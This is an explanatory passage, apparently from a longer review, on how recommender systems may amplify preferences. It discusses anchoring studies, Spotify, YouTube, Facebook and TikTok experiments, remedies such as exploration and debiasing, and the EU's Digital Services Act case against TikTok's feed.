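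Later work by Adomavicius and colleagues supports this reading, because lists of top recommendations had no detectable effect on ratings unless the lists included predicted scores. Anchoring is therefore unlikely to cause preference amplification on a service like TikTok, which doesn't show predicted scores.

However, anchoring can also affect decisions about money. In another of their experiments, people listened to samples of songs and named the price they would pay for each, up to 99 cents. Raising the predicted rating they saw by one star raised that price by almost 20%. This shows that the effect isn't limited to how people fill in rating scales, but it doesn't necessarily mean that their tastes changed, because they might have treated the prediction as evidence of how good the song was.

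For repeated exposure to increase liking, a person would have to see many similar items, with or without a rating displayed, and each would have to leave some effect that lasted until the next. The anchoring experiments, however, showed each item once and asked for a rating immediately, so they could not detect the growing familiarity that might raise liking, or the boredom that lowers it in satiation models. Adomavicius and colleagues list as an open question whether the anchoring effect persists after a day, a week or a month.

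### How altered ratings reach the training data

Adomavicius and colleagues use the term "preference pollution" for a recommendation's influence on the rating a person gives after consuming the item. The system then trains on ratings it helped to produce, although most recommenders that use ratings treat them as independent evidence of what people like.

The joke experiment suggests a simple formula for this:

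reported rating = own rating + 0.35 × (displayed prediction − own rating)

Suppose Ruth would give a film 3 stars if she had seen no prediction, but the system shows her a prediction of 4 and she rates the film 3.35. The system records an error of 0.65 stars when the true error is 1, so it seems more accurate than it is and gets a weaker signal to correct its predictions.

If the system then predicts 3.35 for a similar film, Ruth reports 3.12, and in the next round she reports 3.04. Under this formula, pollution delays the correction but does not stop it, and the prediction ends up at her own rating. The second television experiment is consistent with this. People who saw accurate predictions rated shows 0.13 stars above the prediction on average, and people who saw none rated them 0.14 above it, so seeing an accurate prediction did not inflate liking.

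A full recommender is more complicated because it also uses Ruth's biased ratings to make predictions for other people. Adomavicius and colleagues leave open whether the bias accumulates or the system corrects it over time.

*De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) describes using an algorithm to remove the bias from ratings afterwards as very problematic, probably because anchoring varies so much between users and items. In the joke experiment, the correlation between the altered prediction and a person's rating averaged 0.37 but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87. Applying the same correction to everyone would overcorrect some ratings and undercorrect others.

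Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues found in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* that showing predictions as graphics caused less bias than showing them as numbers, although no design removed the bias completely. An operator could avoid the problem by not showing predictions, but some people find them useful.

### Podcasts and purchases

Two large field experiments measured what people consumed rather than how they rated it. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) studied 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never played or followed a podcast there. For two weeks in spring 2019, they all saw ten podcast suggestions near the top of the app's home screen. One group's suggestions came from a neural network that used their music listening and demographic details. The comparison group saw the podcasts most popular among people of their gender, age group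 and country.

In *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (2017, published 2019), Lee and Hosanagar studied 1,138,238 visitors to the Canadian website of a large retailer over two weeks in August 2013. About 11% of visitors saw a panel of products that people with similar browsing had viewed, and 12% saw a panel based on purchases. The rest saw no recommendations.

| | Spotify | Retailer |
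|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | Popular podcasts | No recommendations |
| Amount consumed | 29% more plays | About 5% more purchases per visitor |
| Individual diversity | 11.5% lower entropy among people who played a podcast | Little or no change |
| Collective diversity | Higher | Lower |

The two experiments had opposite effects on collective diversity. Holtz and colleagues suggest that differences in the algorithms, settings and measures could all contribute. The measures can't be the whole explanation, because the Gini coefficient for total plays on Spotify also fell, from 0.69 to 0.64, so plays were spread more evenly over podcasts.

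The results probably also depend on what the recommendations are compared with. Replacing a list of popular items with personal recommendations should spread people's choices across more items. Adding recommendations where there were none can concentrate choices, since collaborative filtering tends to favour products that already have many buyers. Lee and Hosanagar found that shoppers explored new products, but similar shoppers explored the same ones. Sales of niche products rose, but their market share fell because sales of popular products rose even more.

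### How much the individual results can tell

Average entropy on Spotify fell by 0.07, from about 0.62 to 0.55, which looks like evidence of narrowing. The fall is small in absolute terms, equivalent to going from roughly 1.9 to 1.7 equally used categories. Personalization also led more people to try a podcast at all, so the listeners in the two groups were not strictly comparable. Holtz and colleagues therefore made a separate estimate for people who would have played a podcast in either group. This estimate was also a fall of 0.07, assuming that age, gender and account age captured the relevant differences.

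Most of these people played very few podcasts. Those who played a podcast only because of the personalized suggestions played an average of 1.5. With so few plays, entropy depends heavily on how podcasts are tagged. Holtz and colleagues split each play evenly among the podcast's category tags, so a single play has an entropy of 0.69 if the podcast has two tags and zero if it has one. The average would fall by 0.07 if one listener in ten switched from a podcast with two tags to a podcast with one. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of the fall comes from such differences in tagging.

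The retail data have the same weakness. Only 1.5% of visitors bought anything, and those who did averaged 2.5 purchases. Two weeks of such sparse shopping could hardly show whether someone's tastes had narrowed. Lee and Hosanagar call the changes in individual diversity statistically insignificant, although their chart marks one of them as significant at the 5% level.

Neither trial had much of a feedback loop. Spotify chose the suggestions before the trial and never updated them, and the row of suggestions disappeared once someone had played or followed a podcast. The retailer updated its recommender every three days, but 77% of visitors saw no recommendations, so most of the new data came from people the recommendations had not influenced.

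The Spotify trial offers some evidence about changing tastes. The personalized group also played 10% more podcasts from other parts of the app, where the experiment changed nothing, and the entropy of those plays was 3% lower. Holtz and colleagues take this as a sign that recommendations can affect preferences. They also cite an experiment by Claussen and others on a news site, in which personalization reduced the variety of what people read even in sections that were not personalized.

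A simpler explanation for the podcast results, however, is that someone who discovers a podcast on the home screen may later return to it through search or their library, without any change in what they enjoy.

After the Spotify trial ended, its effects on plays from the home screen and elsewhere quickly shrank, and some disappeared. Holtz and colleagues infer that short exposure to personalized suggestions does not change long-term listening. The first weeks of the follow-up are the most informative, because in late May Spotify gave the suggestions to everyone, including the former comparison group.

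### Slanted videos and political opinions

Experiments on political content have an advantage, which is that researchers can ask people directly what they think. Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, built a video site that looked like YouTube, with real YouTube videos and recommendations. They ran three experiments on gun control and the minimum wage with 7,851 people.

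Participants first answered a survey. A week later, they watched up to five videos, choosing each one after the first from four recommendations. For one group, most recommendations had the same slant as the video they had just watched. The other group got an equal mix of videos from both sides. Afterwards, everyone answered a second survey.

The slanted recommendations changed which videos people chose and how long they stayed on the site, but had little effect on their policy views, their feelings about the other party or their trust in the media. The published version, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, covers four experiments with nearly 9,000 people and reaches the same conclusion. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, participants watched for an average of 23 minutes.

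Other researchers have changed the feeds of working social networks for longer. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) summarizes two such studies. Guess and others changed Facebook and Instagram feeds during the 2020 US election. People saw different content, but several political attitudes did not measurably change over three months. Gauthier and others (2026) found that X's algorithmic feed increased engagement and shifted some political opinions compared with a chronological feed.

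In a ten-day experiment on X during the 2024 campaign, Piccardi and others varied how many posts expressing hostility toward political opponents or antidemocratic attitudes appeared in the feeds of 1,256 people. Those who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer toward the opposing party, by a little over 2 points on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt colder by a similar amount. The researchers compare this to about three years of change in Americans' feelings toward the other party.

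An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain suggests that changing how hostile a feed is has a measurable effect, while changing its ideological mix often does little. The type of content could therefore matter more than how narrow the feed is, though the Piccardi experiment did not test narrowing itself. The expert also cautions against generalizing from a heated election period and from users who already saw a lot of politics.

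### What a short trial can miss

A null result does not rule out small effects. In a trial with 2,000 people in each group, whose answers typically vary by 25 points on a 100-point scale, the margin of error for the difference between groups is about 1.5 points either way, so an effect of 0.2 points would be too small to detect. Liu and colleagues warn that academic experiments can only detect effects above a certain size, and that their design does not address long-term exposure or especially susceptible people.

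Whether an invisible effect matters depends on how much of it remains when the person next opens the app. Suppose each session adds 0.2 points:

| Share of the effect that remains at the next session | Total after 100 sessions |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4 points |
| 95% | 4 points |
| 100% | 20 points |

A 23-minute trial can't distinguish between these cases, but it is evidence against large, immediate effects, such as a single evening of one-sided recommendations turning ordinary viewers into partisans. The Spotify effects faded, which suggests that some influence wears off, but podcast listening after a two-week trial may not predict political attitudes or video tastes after years of use.

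The Facebook and Instagram result is harder to dismiss because three months allows many sessions. But many participants had presumably used ranked feeds for years, and three months with a different feed might not undo any earlier influence. A trial that starts with new users would better test how attitudes form.

Trials that compare two feeds also miss any effect that both groups share. In the two-item version of the 2021 model, tastes become more extreme just as fast under random recommendations as under strict ranking, so an experiment comparing the two would find no difference even though everyone's tastes were drifting. Clementson describes another shared effect, in which people learn what to post from which messages ranking rewards. This gradually changes the material available to everyone, including users in both groups.

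### A political opinion is not a taste

Preference amplification is about wanting more of some kind of content, whereas political experiments mostly measure people's opinions. A person could start watching gun videos every night without changing their mind about gun laws, or enjoy videos by people they disagree with. One persuasive video could also change someone's opinion without making them want to watch another.

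Outside the app, family, party loyalty and news coverage also reinforce people's opinions on gun control. A liking for bread videos has less outside support and may be easier to change. If so, the null results on politics would underestimate how far recommendations can shift entertainment tastes. The opposite is also possible, because people get bored with a genre more readily than they give up a conviction. The experiments on attitudes provide no evidence either way.

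The viewing choices that Liu and colleagues recorded are closer to a measure of taste. But the two groups chose from different recommendations, and people who are mainly offered slanted videos will watch more of them whatever they prefer. To test whether tastes changed, an experiment would end by offering both groups the same varied selection. If people who had seen a narrower feed then chose more of that feed's content than the other group did, their tastes would have changed, at least briefly.

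### How the effects compare with the assumed drift

In the 2021 model, the outcome depends on how strongly a person's liking responds to the system's estimate. Suppose the estimate matches the person's liking and then rises by one percentage point. If liking rises by less than a point, the person's next reactions pull the estimate back down. If liking rises by more than a point, the estimate is now too low, and further feedback pushes it higher.

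For scores near zero, where the response matters most, the model assumes that a user's liking rises by much more than the estimate does. By its equations, a one-point rise in the estimate raises liking by 3.3 points for a user with a sensitivity γ of 0.5, and by 1.9 points at a γ of 0.2, the lowest value in the simulations by Kalimeris and colleagues. In the anchoring experiments, ratings rose by only 0.17 to 0.35 stars for each star added to the prediction, about a twentieth to a tenth of the response at a γ of 0.5.

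The direction also differs, because people's ratings moved toward the displayed prediction and stopped short of it, whereas users' liking in the model goes beyond the estimate. When the researchers raised the predictions for jokes by 1.5 stars, people rated them 0.53 stars above the original prediction, which is 13% of the distance from 1 star to 5. That is not far below the model's largest gap between liking and estimate at a γ of 0.5, which is 17 percentage points.

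This comparison is rough, partly because star ratings and probabilities are different measures. The anchoring experiments could overstate changes in taste, since much of the effect seems to arise when people choose their answer. They could also understate the effect of a feed. Feed users don't see the system's scores, so any drift in their tastes would have to come from watching many similar videos, which the laboratory participants never did.

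Trials that measure attitudes are even harder to compare with the model, because the model does not specify how much time an update represents. In the two-item example, the user's chance of liking the favoured item rises from 71% to 84% in three updates. If each update represents one video, a change that large should appear within a short viewing session. If each represents a month of use, the three-month trial on Facebook and Instagram would cover only three updates.

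## Trials of ways to reduce concentration

An operator can weaken the feedback loop by changing how fast the system learns, what it can recommend, how it ranks items or which data it trains on. Users can counter the loop with the app's controls, and regulators can demand a different design. The live trials of these remedies measured what people saw and how much they used the service, so they can show a change in exposure or engagement but not in taste.

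### Slower learning

In the 2021 model, the learning rate sets how far each reaction moves the user embedding. Kalimeris and colleagues tried four ways of setting it, using their artificial catalogue with a small share of problematic items. One kept the rate at 1, and two lowered it after every 20 rounds. The fourth gave each number in the embedding its own rate, 1 divided by that number, so large numbers changed more slowly. Smaller updates kept the recommendations more varied.

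The earlier two-item example suggests that caution has to start early. The table shows results calculated from the model's equations with γ = 0.5 and a starting embedding of 0.30, where k is the number of completed blocks of 20 rounds.

| Learning rate | Rate in rounds 181–200 | Sum of rates over 200 rounds | Embedding after 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 200 | 2.3 |
| 1 / (1 + √k) | 0.25 | 80 | 2.1 |
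| 1 / (1 + k) | 0.1 | 59 | 2.0 |

All three schedules use the full rate for the first 20 rounds. By then the embedding has reached 1.70, and at a β of 1 the system shows the liked item 97% of the time, so lowering the rate afterwards makes little difference. In a larger catalogue the embedding can keep growing quickly for longer, so a falling rate has more effect. But under both falling schedules the rates still add up to infinity over time, so they only delay the growth. Shrinkage, by contrast, pulls the embedding back towards zero at every update.

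The fourth schedule is flawed because it slows down numbers above 1 but speeds up those below 1. A number of 0.1, for example, gets a rate of 10. The formula, taken literally, also gives negative numbers a negative rate, which would push them the wrong way. The simulated users started with only positive numbers, so negative rates may never have occurred in the experiment.

Slower learning also has a cost for users. If Ruth gets tired of bread videos, a cautious app will take longer to notice.

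### Removing most of the problematic content

An operator can also remove problematic items from the catalogue. Kalimeris and colleagues simulated this with a catalogue of 100,000 items, reducing the share of problematic items from 1% to 0.75%, 0.5%, 0.25% and 0.1%. The simulated users leaned toward such items from the start, and at every level their chance of being shown one kept rising as they interacted with the system.

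A tenfold cut achieves so little because it only divides the total weight of the problematic items in the softmax formula by ten, while that weight grows exponentially with their scores. Suppose that β is 1 and that all 15 numbers in the user embedding are equal. If problematic items are 1% of the catalogue, they make up half of the recommendations once each number reaches 0.32. Cutting them to 0.1% raises that threshold to 0.49, so the cut delays the outcome only until the embedding has grown by about another 50%.

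The embedding can grow even if the system rarely shows problematic items. Some ordinary items also match the user's initial preferences, and each positive reaction to one of them raises the scores of the problematic items. Kalimeris and colleagues call these ordinary items a "bridge" and suggest that on a real platform they could be borderline videos, which come close to breaking its rules.

This result depends on the assumption that users' tastes always exceed the system's estimate. The finding about rare items applies more broadly, because any system that learns quickly and ranks steeply can find the few items that suit an unusual taste. As the paper notes, this is usually good. It lets someone with a rare hobby find videos about it.

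### Facebook's trial of lower rankings

Kalimeris and colleagues considered it infeasible to change the learning rate of a system in production, so they changed the ranking instead in a live trial on a large video recommender at Facebook. The trial concerned borderline nudity, which is mild content that Facebook's rules allow but some people may find objectionable, especially when they see it repeatedly.

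A classifier estimated the probability that each video contained such content, and the researchers counted videos above a threshold probability as borderline. They looked for users for whom borderline videos averaged more than 25% of what they saw over a week. For those in the treatment group, the system multiplied the score of every borderline video by 0.1 in later sessions. The treatment and control groups had about 37,000 users each, and the trial lasted three weeks.

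Both groups saw about the same number of borderline videos at the start. The treatment group then saw progressively fewer than the control group, and the difference was statistically significant. Its likes, comments and other interactions with all content rose by up to 2%.

The treatment was meant to reduce exposure, so the fall in exposure shows only that the demotion worked as intended. The increase in interactions is more informative, because an operator might have feared a loss. But "up to 2%" is a maximum, and the paper gives neither an average nor a margin of error. Interactions could also rise without anyone enjoying the feed more, since friends can see likes and comments, and people may be less willing to leave them on borderline videos than on others.

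The trial did not test preference amplification, because the researchers never measured whether users' liking for borderline videos had changed. The widening gap between the groups fits a feedback loop, since a system that shows fewer borderline videos gets fewer good reactions to them and may lower its estimate of how much users like them. But that estimate could fall without any change in users' taste.

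The paper's simulation also gives reason to doubt that the effect of a fixed demotion lasts. The paper treats the Facebook score as a version of an item's chance of being shown in the model. Multiplying that chance by 0.1 for one type of item has the same effect in the model as removing nine in ten of those items from the catalogue, and the effect of that removal wore off in the simulation. Three weeks may be too short to see whether this happens with real users.

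TikTok ran a much larger test of a change meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a sealed company document, first reported by Bloomberg, according to which TikTok withheld the change from 10% of its US users, about 15 million people, to measure its effect on engagement. *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026) reports that this group included a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok's review found that he had viewed more than 7,500 videos in his last two weeks, 73% of which had themes of sadness or personal struggles.

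One person's history cannot show what the safety change would have done for him. Comparing the 15 million users with everyone else could show whether the change made feeds more varied, and perhaps whether it affected what people later watched. The reports on the document describe the test's design but give no such results.

### Showing people less certain choices

Exploration means recommending some items that the system is unsure about to learn from users' reactions. Jiang and colleagues combined it with a growing pool of items in their simulations. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, tested it on one of the largest short-video platforms, using Google's production recommender. They mainly studied item exploration, which gives new and little-watched videos a chance to find an audience, as distinct from user exploration, which helps people discover new interests.

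An ordinary trial would miss much of the benefit of exploration, because if exploration helps a new video succeed, the system soon recommends it to the control group as well. Su and colleagues therefore divided the videos as well as the users, so that each group could see only its own share of the catalogue. In the treatment group, the system reserved some slots for new and little-watched videos. Once a video had received a set number of good reactions, it lost access to these slots and had to compete normally.

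The number of videos that then collected more than 100 further good reactions within a week was 119% higher than in the control group. Over three months, about 50% more videos reached thresholds from 10,000 to 10 million reactions. In another test, the researchers hid a random part of the catalogue from some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users, which they estimated with a survey-based model, fell, and the loss grew over time.

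These are improvements in collective diversity. The best evidence on individual users comes from a third test, which changed the ranking. The system normally ranks videos by its best estimate of how likely the user is to finish them. The test replaced each estimate with a random draw from the range of plausible values. That range is wide when the system has little relevant data, so a video with an uncertain estimate sometimes gets a high draw and moves up the list.

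Over six weeks, users in this test reacted well to 1.25% more topics than the control group did, and the number of satisfied daily users rose. The 1.25% increase would be one extra topic for someone who normally reacts well to 80. The result suggests slightly broader consumption, but people may have reacted to topics they already liked and had not been offered before.

This form of exploration may also do little for someone in Ruth's position. The system's uncertainty estimates were highest for new and unpopular videos, and they hardly depended on how active the user was. A popular football video that the app had stopped showing her would probably get only a small boost, because the system already has plenty of data about it.

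User exploration addresses concentration directly by introducing people to new interests. In *LLMs for User Interest Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2024), Google researchers used the language model Gemini Pro to suggest new interests based on two groups of videos from a user's history. They fine-tuned it on past cases in which people had taken up something new. In live experiments on a short-video platform with billions of users, its recommendations were more novel and of better quality than those of existing models, including some designed for exploration.

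YouTube has tested a system, described in *Beyond Item Dissimilarities* (2024), that estimates whether a user currently wants something new or something familiar and makes the recommendations more or less varied to match. This avoids forcing variety on people who don't want it. However, someone whose interests have narrowed may seldom seem to want anything new, so the system could offer the least variety to the people with the narrowest feeds.

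### A sleep campaign that kept people awake

A campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms shows how a small, temporary change can feed back into a recommender. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers it was late and time to sleep. For about a week in spring 2022, between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the scores of these videos for a random 10% of its users. The boost stopped for each user once one reminder had appeared in their feed.

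The researchers compared 100,000 people from this group with 100,000 others. Late-night use rose by 14.75% in the group with the boost, and total use rose by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the campaign ended.

Luo and colleagues attribute the lasting effect to what they call forced exploration. In their account, the recommender had underestimated some people's interest in celebrities and rarely showed them celebrity videos, much as Ruth's app did with football. The reminders supplied the missing evidence of that interest, so the system then gave more weight to related content, and people stayed longer because the feed suited them better.

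The random assignment makes it likely that the campaign caused the increase, but it does not show how. Watching a favourite actor could also have strengthened a person's interest in celebrities, and this change in taste would lead to the same later recommendations. The effect is also surprisingly large. Only 18% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group, so an increase of almost 15% in late-night use would have to come from roughly one user in six, after a single boosted clip.

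Adding variety to a feed can give the system a new interest to concentrate on, whatever the mechanism. A trial that ends when the intervention ends would not detect this.

### Correcting the data

A system can also keep its recommendations as they are and change how it learns from people's reactions to them. The aim is to estimate what people would have done if the system had not chosen what they saw.

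The best-known method gives more weight to reactions that the system was unlikely to collect. Suppose that 1,000 people use Ruth's app. Half are football fans, who would like a certain match report 70% of the time, and half are not, and would like it 30% of the time. The true average is 50%. The app shows the report to 80% of the fans and 10% of the others:

| | Saw the report | Liked it | Weight (1 / chance of being shown) | Weighted views | Weighted likes |
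|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fans | 400 | 280 | 1.25 | 500 | 350 |
| Others | 50 | 15 | 10 | 500 | 150 |

The raw data suggest that 66% of people like the report (295 of 450). The weighted data give the correct 50% (500 of 1,000).

This correction works only if the system knows each user's chance of being shown the item and that chance is never zero. If the app had shown the report only to fans, no weight could recover the others' opinion. Very small chances make the estimate erratic, because a few reactions get enormous weights. The correction therefore needs some exploration, which a recommender that always shows its top-ranked items doesn't provide.

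*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, 2022) describes a method that estimates how a user would rate an item if the system recommended it. This can differ from how users rated the items the system did recommend, because the system's predictions influence which ratings it collects. Adjusting for those predictions removes this influence from the estimate. In simulations, the method gave better recommendations than earlier corrections. *Correcting the User Feedback-Loop Bias for Recommendation Systems* (2021) tested a correction on real ratings, where it reduced prediction errors and made the recommendations more diverse.

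Some corrections address popularity bias more than individual narrowing. *DPR* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much exposure each item has built up over repeated rounds and weights the training data accordingly. The estimate depends on the item's total number of interactions and is the same for every user, so it can help detect that the app shows bread videos to too many people, but not that it has stopped showing football to Ruth.

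Xu and colleagues also found that too much correction can make recommendations worse. They used a dataset of coat ratings, some for coats that users had chosen to rate and some for coats assigned at random. As they added more of the random data to the training set, recommendations improved at first and then got worse. They suggest that popularity contains useful information, for example about what is in fashion.

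A perfect correction would fix Ruth's case from the first section, in which her tastes stay the same but the app underestimates how much she likes football. It would not help a person whose taste really has narrowed, because the corrected estimate would also be narrow.

### A penalty for harm

Another remedy changes the system's goal. In the model by Chee and colleagues, the platform never recommends harmful items, but users can ignore its recommendations and find such items elsewhere. The platform tries to maximize

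chance of a click − λ × chance of a harmful choice

where λ sets how much harm counts. If tastes are fixed, this penalty has no effect at all. The paper proves that the best policy for any λ is to recommend the items the user likes most, exactly as a system without the penalty would, because every click on a recommendation is a moment when the user isn't choosing something harmful.

The answer changes if people's tastes move toward what they consume. A harmless item can then make a similar harmful one more attractive later, much like the bridge in the 2021 simulation, so the system may do better to recommend something slightly less appealing but less similar to the harmful items. Engineers might look for such a policy by alternating between choosing the best recommendations for the current taste and working out where that taste will settle. Chee and colleagues prove that this can give arbitrarily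 bad results, because each choice still treats the taste as fixed. Their method chooses recommendations while accounting for how they will change the taste.

They compared it with a policy that ignores changes in taste, using film ratings from 100 users in each of five genres. Films with the most severe rating in any category of the IMDb parental guide counted as harmful.

| Genre | Clicks, ignoring taste change | Clicks, allowing for it | Harmful choices, ignoring taste change | Harmful choices, allowing for it |
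|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 77.8% | 81.0% | 7.1% | 5.5% |
| Adventure | 64.5% | 67.6% | 4.8% | 4.1% |
| Comedy | 64.5% | 71.7% | 6.2% | 4.5% |
| Fantasy | 60.3% | 64.9% | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| Science fiction | 74.9% | 81.2% | 5.4% | 3.7% |

The new policy did better on both measures in every genre. Much of the reduction in harm came from keeping users on the platform. For action films, users turned down the recommendations 19% of the time instead of 22%, which accounts for more than half of the improvement. Fewer refusals count as a benefit only because the model assumes that everything the platform recommends is harmless.

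The way the simulated users changed also matched the method's assumptions exactly. Before using the method, an operator would have to find out how real users' tastes respond to recommendations, which the experiments in the previous section leave uncertain.

### Letting users choose

Some researchers prefer to give people control over the recommender. In *Beyond Centralization*, Slokom and Bellogin (2026) ran a film recommender for 53 days with 22 participants and a catalogue of 8,807 titles. Participants could switch between ordinary personalized recommendations and a more diverse mode, in which 60% of the list came from a variety of genres. They could also see why the system had recommended a film and ask it not to recommend that film again.

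Participants clicked on 65.4% of recommendations in the personalized mode and 62.1% in the diverse mode. Slokom and Bellogin conclude that people prefer personalization when they have the choice, and that diversity works best as an option. The evidence for a preference is weak. If the 1,867 recommendations were split evenly between the modes, the margin of error for the 3.3-point difference would be more than four points. It would be wider still because the clicks come from only 22 people. Participants also chose when to use each mode, so their mood or the time of day could explain the difference. The figures could equally mean that a much more varied list reduced clicks only slightly.

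People used the controls, changing their settings 248 times and asking the system at least 79 times not to recommend something again. They rated their satisfaction at 3.93 out of 5 on average.

The system was federated, meaning each person's viewing history stayed on their device. The device trained a model on that history and sent only the model changes to a central server, with random noise added for privacy. The server averaged the changes from all participants and sent the shared model back.

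Keeping the data local protects privacy, but it doesn't break the feedback loop. If Ruth's phone did all the calculations from the first section, the results would be the same, because her history would still consist of reactions to what the system showed her. The shared model also passes the effects of one person's recommendations on to others. Participants could switch off this sharing to remove other people's influence, but each person's recommendations would still depend on their reactions to earlier ones.

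The most common control on large platforms is a "not interested" button. In the audit by Kaplan and colleagues, TikTok's button greatly reduced how often a topic appeared over the next 200 videos. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that European investigators found that the same button stops working after a while and that refreshing the feed helps only briefly. Both findings about the button could be correct, since a topic may become rare for 200 videos and return later. The investigators keep their test methods secret so that platforms cannot prepare for them, which also prevents other researchers from checking the result.

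A lawsuit by the state of New York raises doubts about another of TikTok's controls, "Algo Refresh", which is supposed to reset a user's recommendations. The state alleges that, in an experiment, TikTok gave thousands of people who tried to use such tools, including children, versions that did nothing (Jones, 2026, *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*). TikTok disputes the allegations (Tech Times UK, 2026, *TikTok Gave Kids Fake ‘Placebo’ Safety Buttons*). If the experiment took place as described, its data could show how much a reset changes what people see and watch.

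*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 people, 32 of whom had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to change other people's feeds. The paper also models a recommender that has learned too little about a minority's tastes and shows its members popular items instead. In the model, if enough other users interact with a niche item, the system learns the minority's taste and recommends the item to the people who want it. The boost must be strong enough for the system to learn the taste, but not so strong that it mistakes the helpers for members of the minority.

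The researchers tested the idea on data from the book site Goodreads, using a small language model as the recommender. They had 80% of the readers who mainly liked bestsellers add niche books to their records. Recommendations for niche readers improved a good deal, while overall accuracy barely changed. This kind of action works against popularity bias, but it would not help a person whose feed has narrowed around their own favourite subject.

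### The European case against TikTok

The European Union is trying to change TikTok's recommender by law. The European Commission objects to the feed's "rabbit hole effect" in a press release of 6 November 2026, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach of Digital Services Act*. The more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission considers this harmful when the content concerns sadness, isolation or body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults.

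*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains two duties that the Digital Services Act gives very large platforms. Article 34 requires them to diligently assess the risks that their design creates or worsens, and Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. The Commission's preliminary view is that TikTok met neither duty. According to Martin, TikTok's own assessments had identified some of the problems, but investigators found that the company had neither analysed them properly nor introduced adequate safeguards.

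The investigators obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. They argue that a series of hundreds of such videos can be damaging even if each one is harmless on its own. Removing content would therefore not solve the problem, and officials stressed that removal was not their aim.

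The Commission can make this case without proving preference amplification, because the alleged harm comes from repeated exposure, which could affect people's wellbeing even if they never came to like the videos more. Audits that measure only what TikTok shows are therefore more useful as legal evidence than as evidence about taste.

The Commission mainly wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want, and to rely less on implicit signals such as viewing time. This would help people who keep watching videos they would rather avoid. Someone who lingers on dieting videos, for example, could tell the app to stop showing them, and the app would have to give that request more weight than the viewing time. But explicit signals can also be part of a feedback loop, because people can like only what the app has shown them, and someone whose interests have narrowed may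 ask for more of the same. Earlier recommendations would have less influence if people chose from a list of all topics and reviewed their choices from time to time.

TikTok can examine the evidence and respond before the Commission makes a final decision, and it could be fined up to 6% of its global annual revenue. Martin reports that TikTok did not immediately comment on the November finding. In February, when the Commission criticized features such as autoplay and infinite scroll in a separate preliminary finding, a spokesperson told Gizmodo that the Commission's account was "categorically false and entirely meritless".

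Isola notes that the findings in the case have implications for other large platforms with similar feeds. In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, published on 16 November, Dittmer (2026) calls for binding design rules instead of quick fixes. The Commission proposed one such rule in September as part of its KIDS Act. The rule would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. As Martin describes it, a feed could still give most of the weight to viewing time, as long as it also used another kind of signal.
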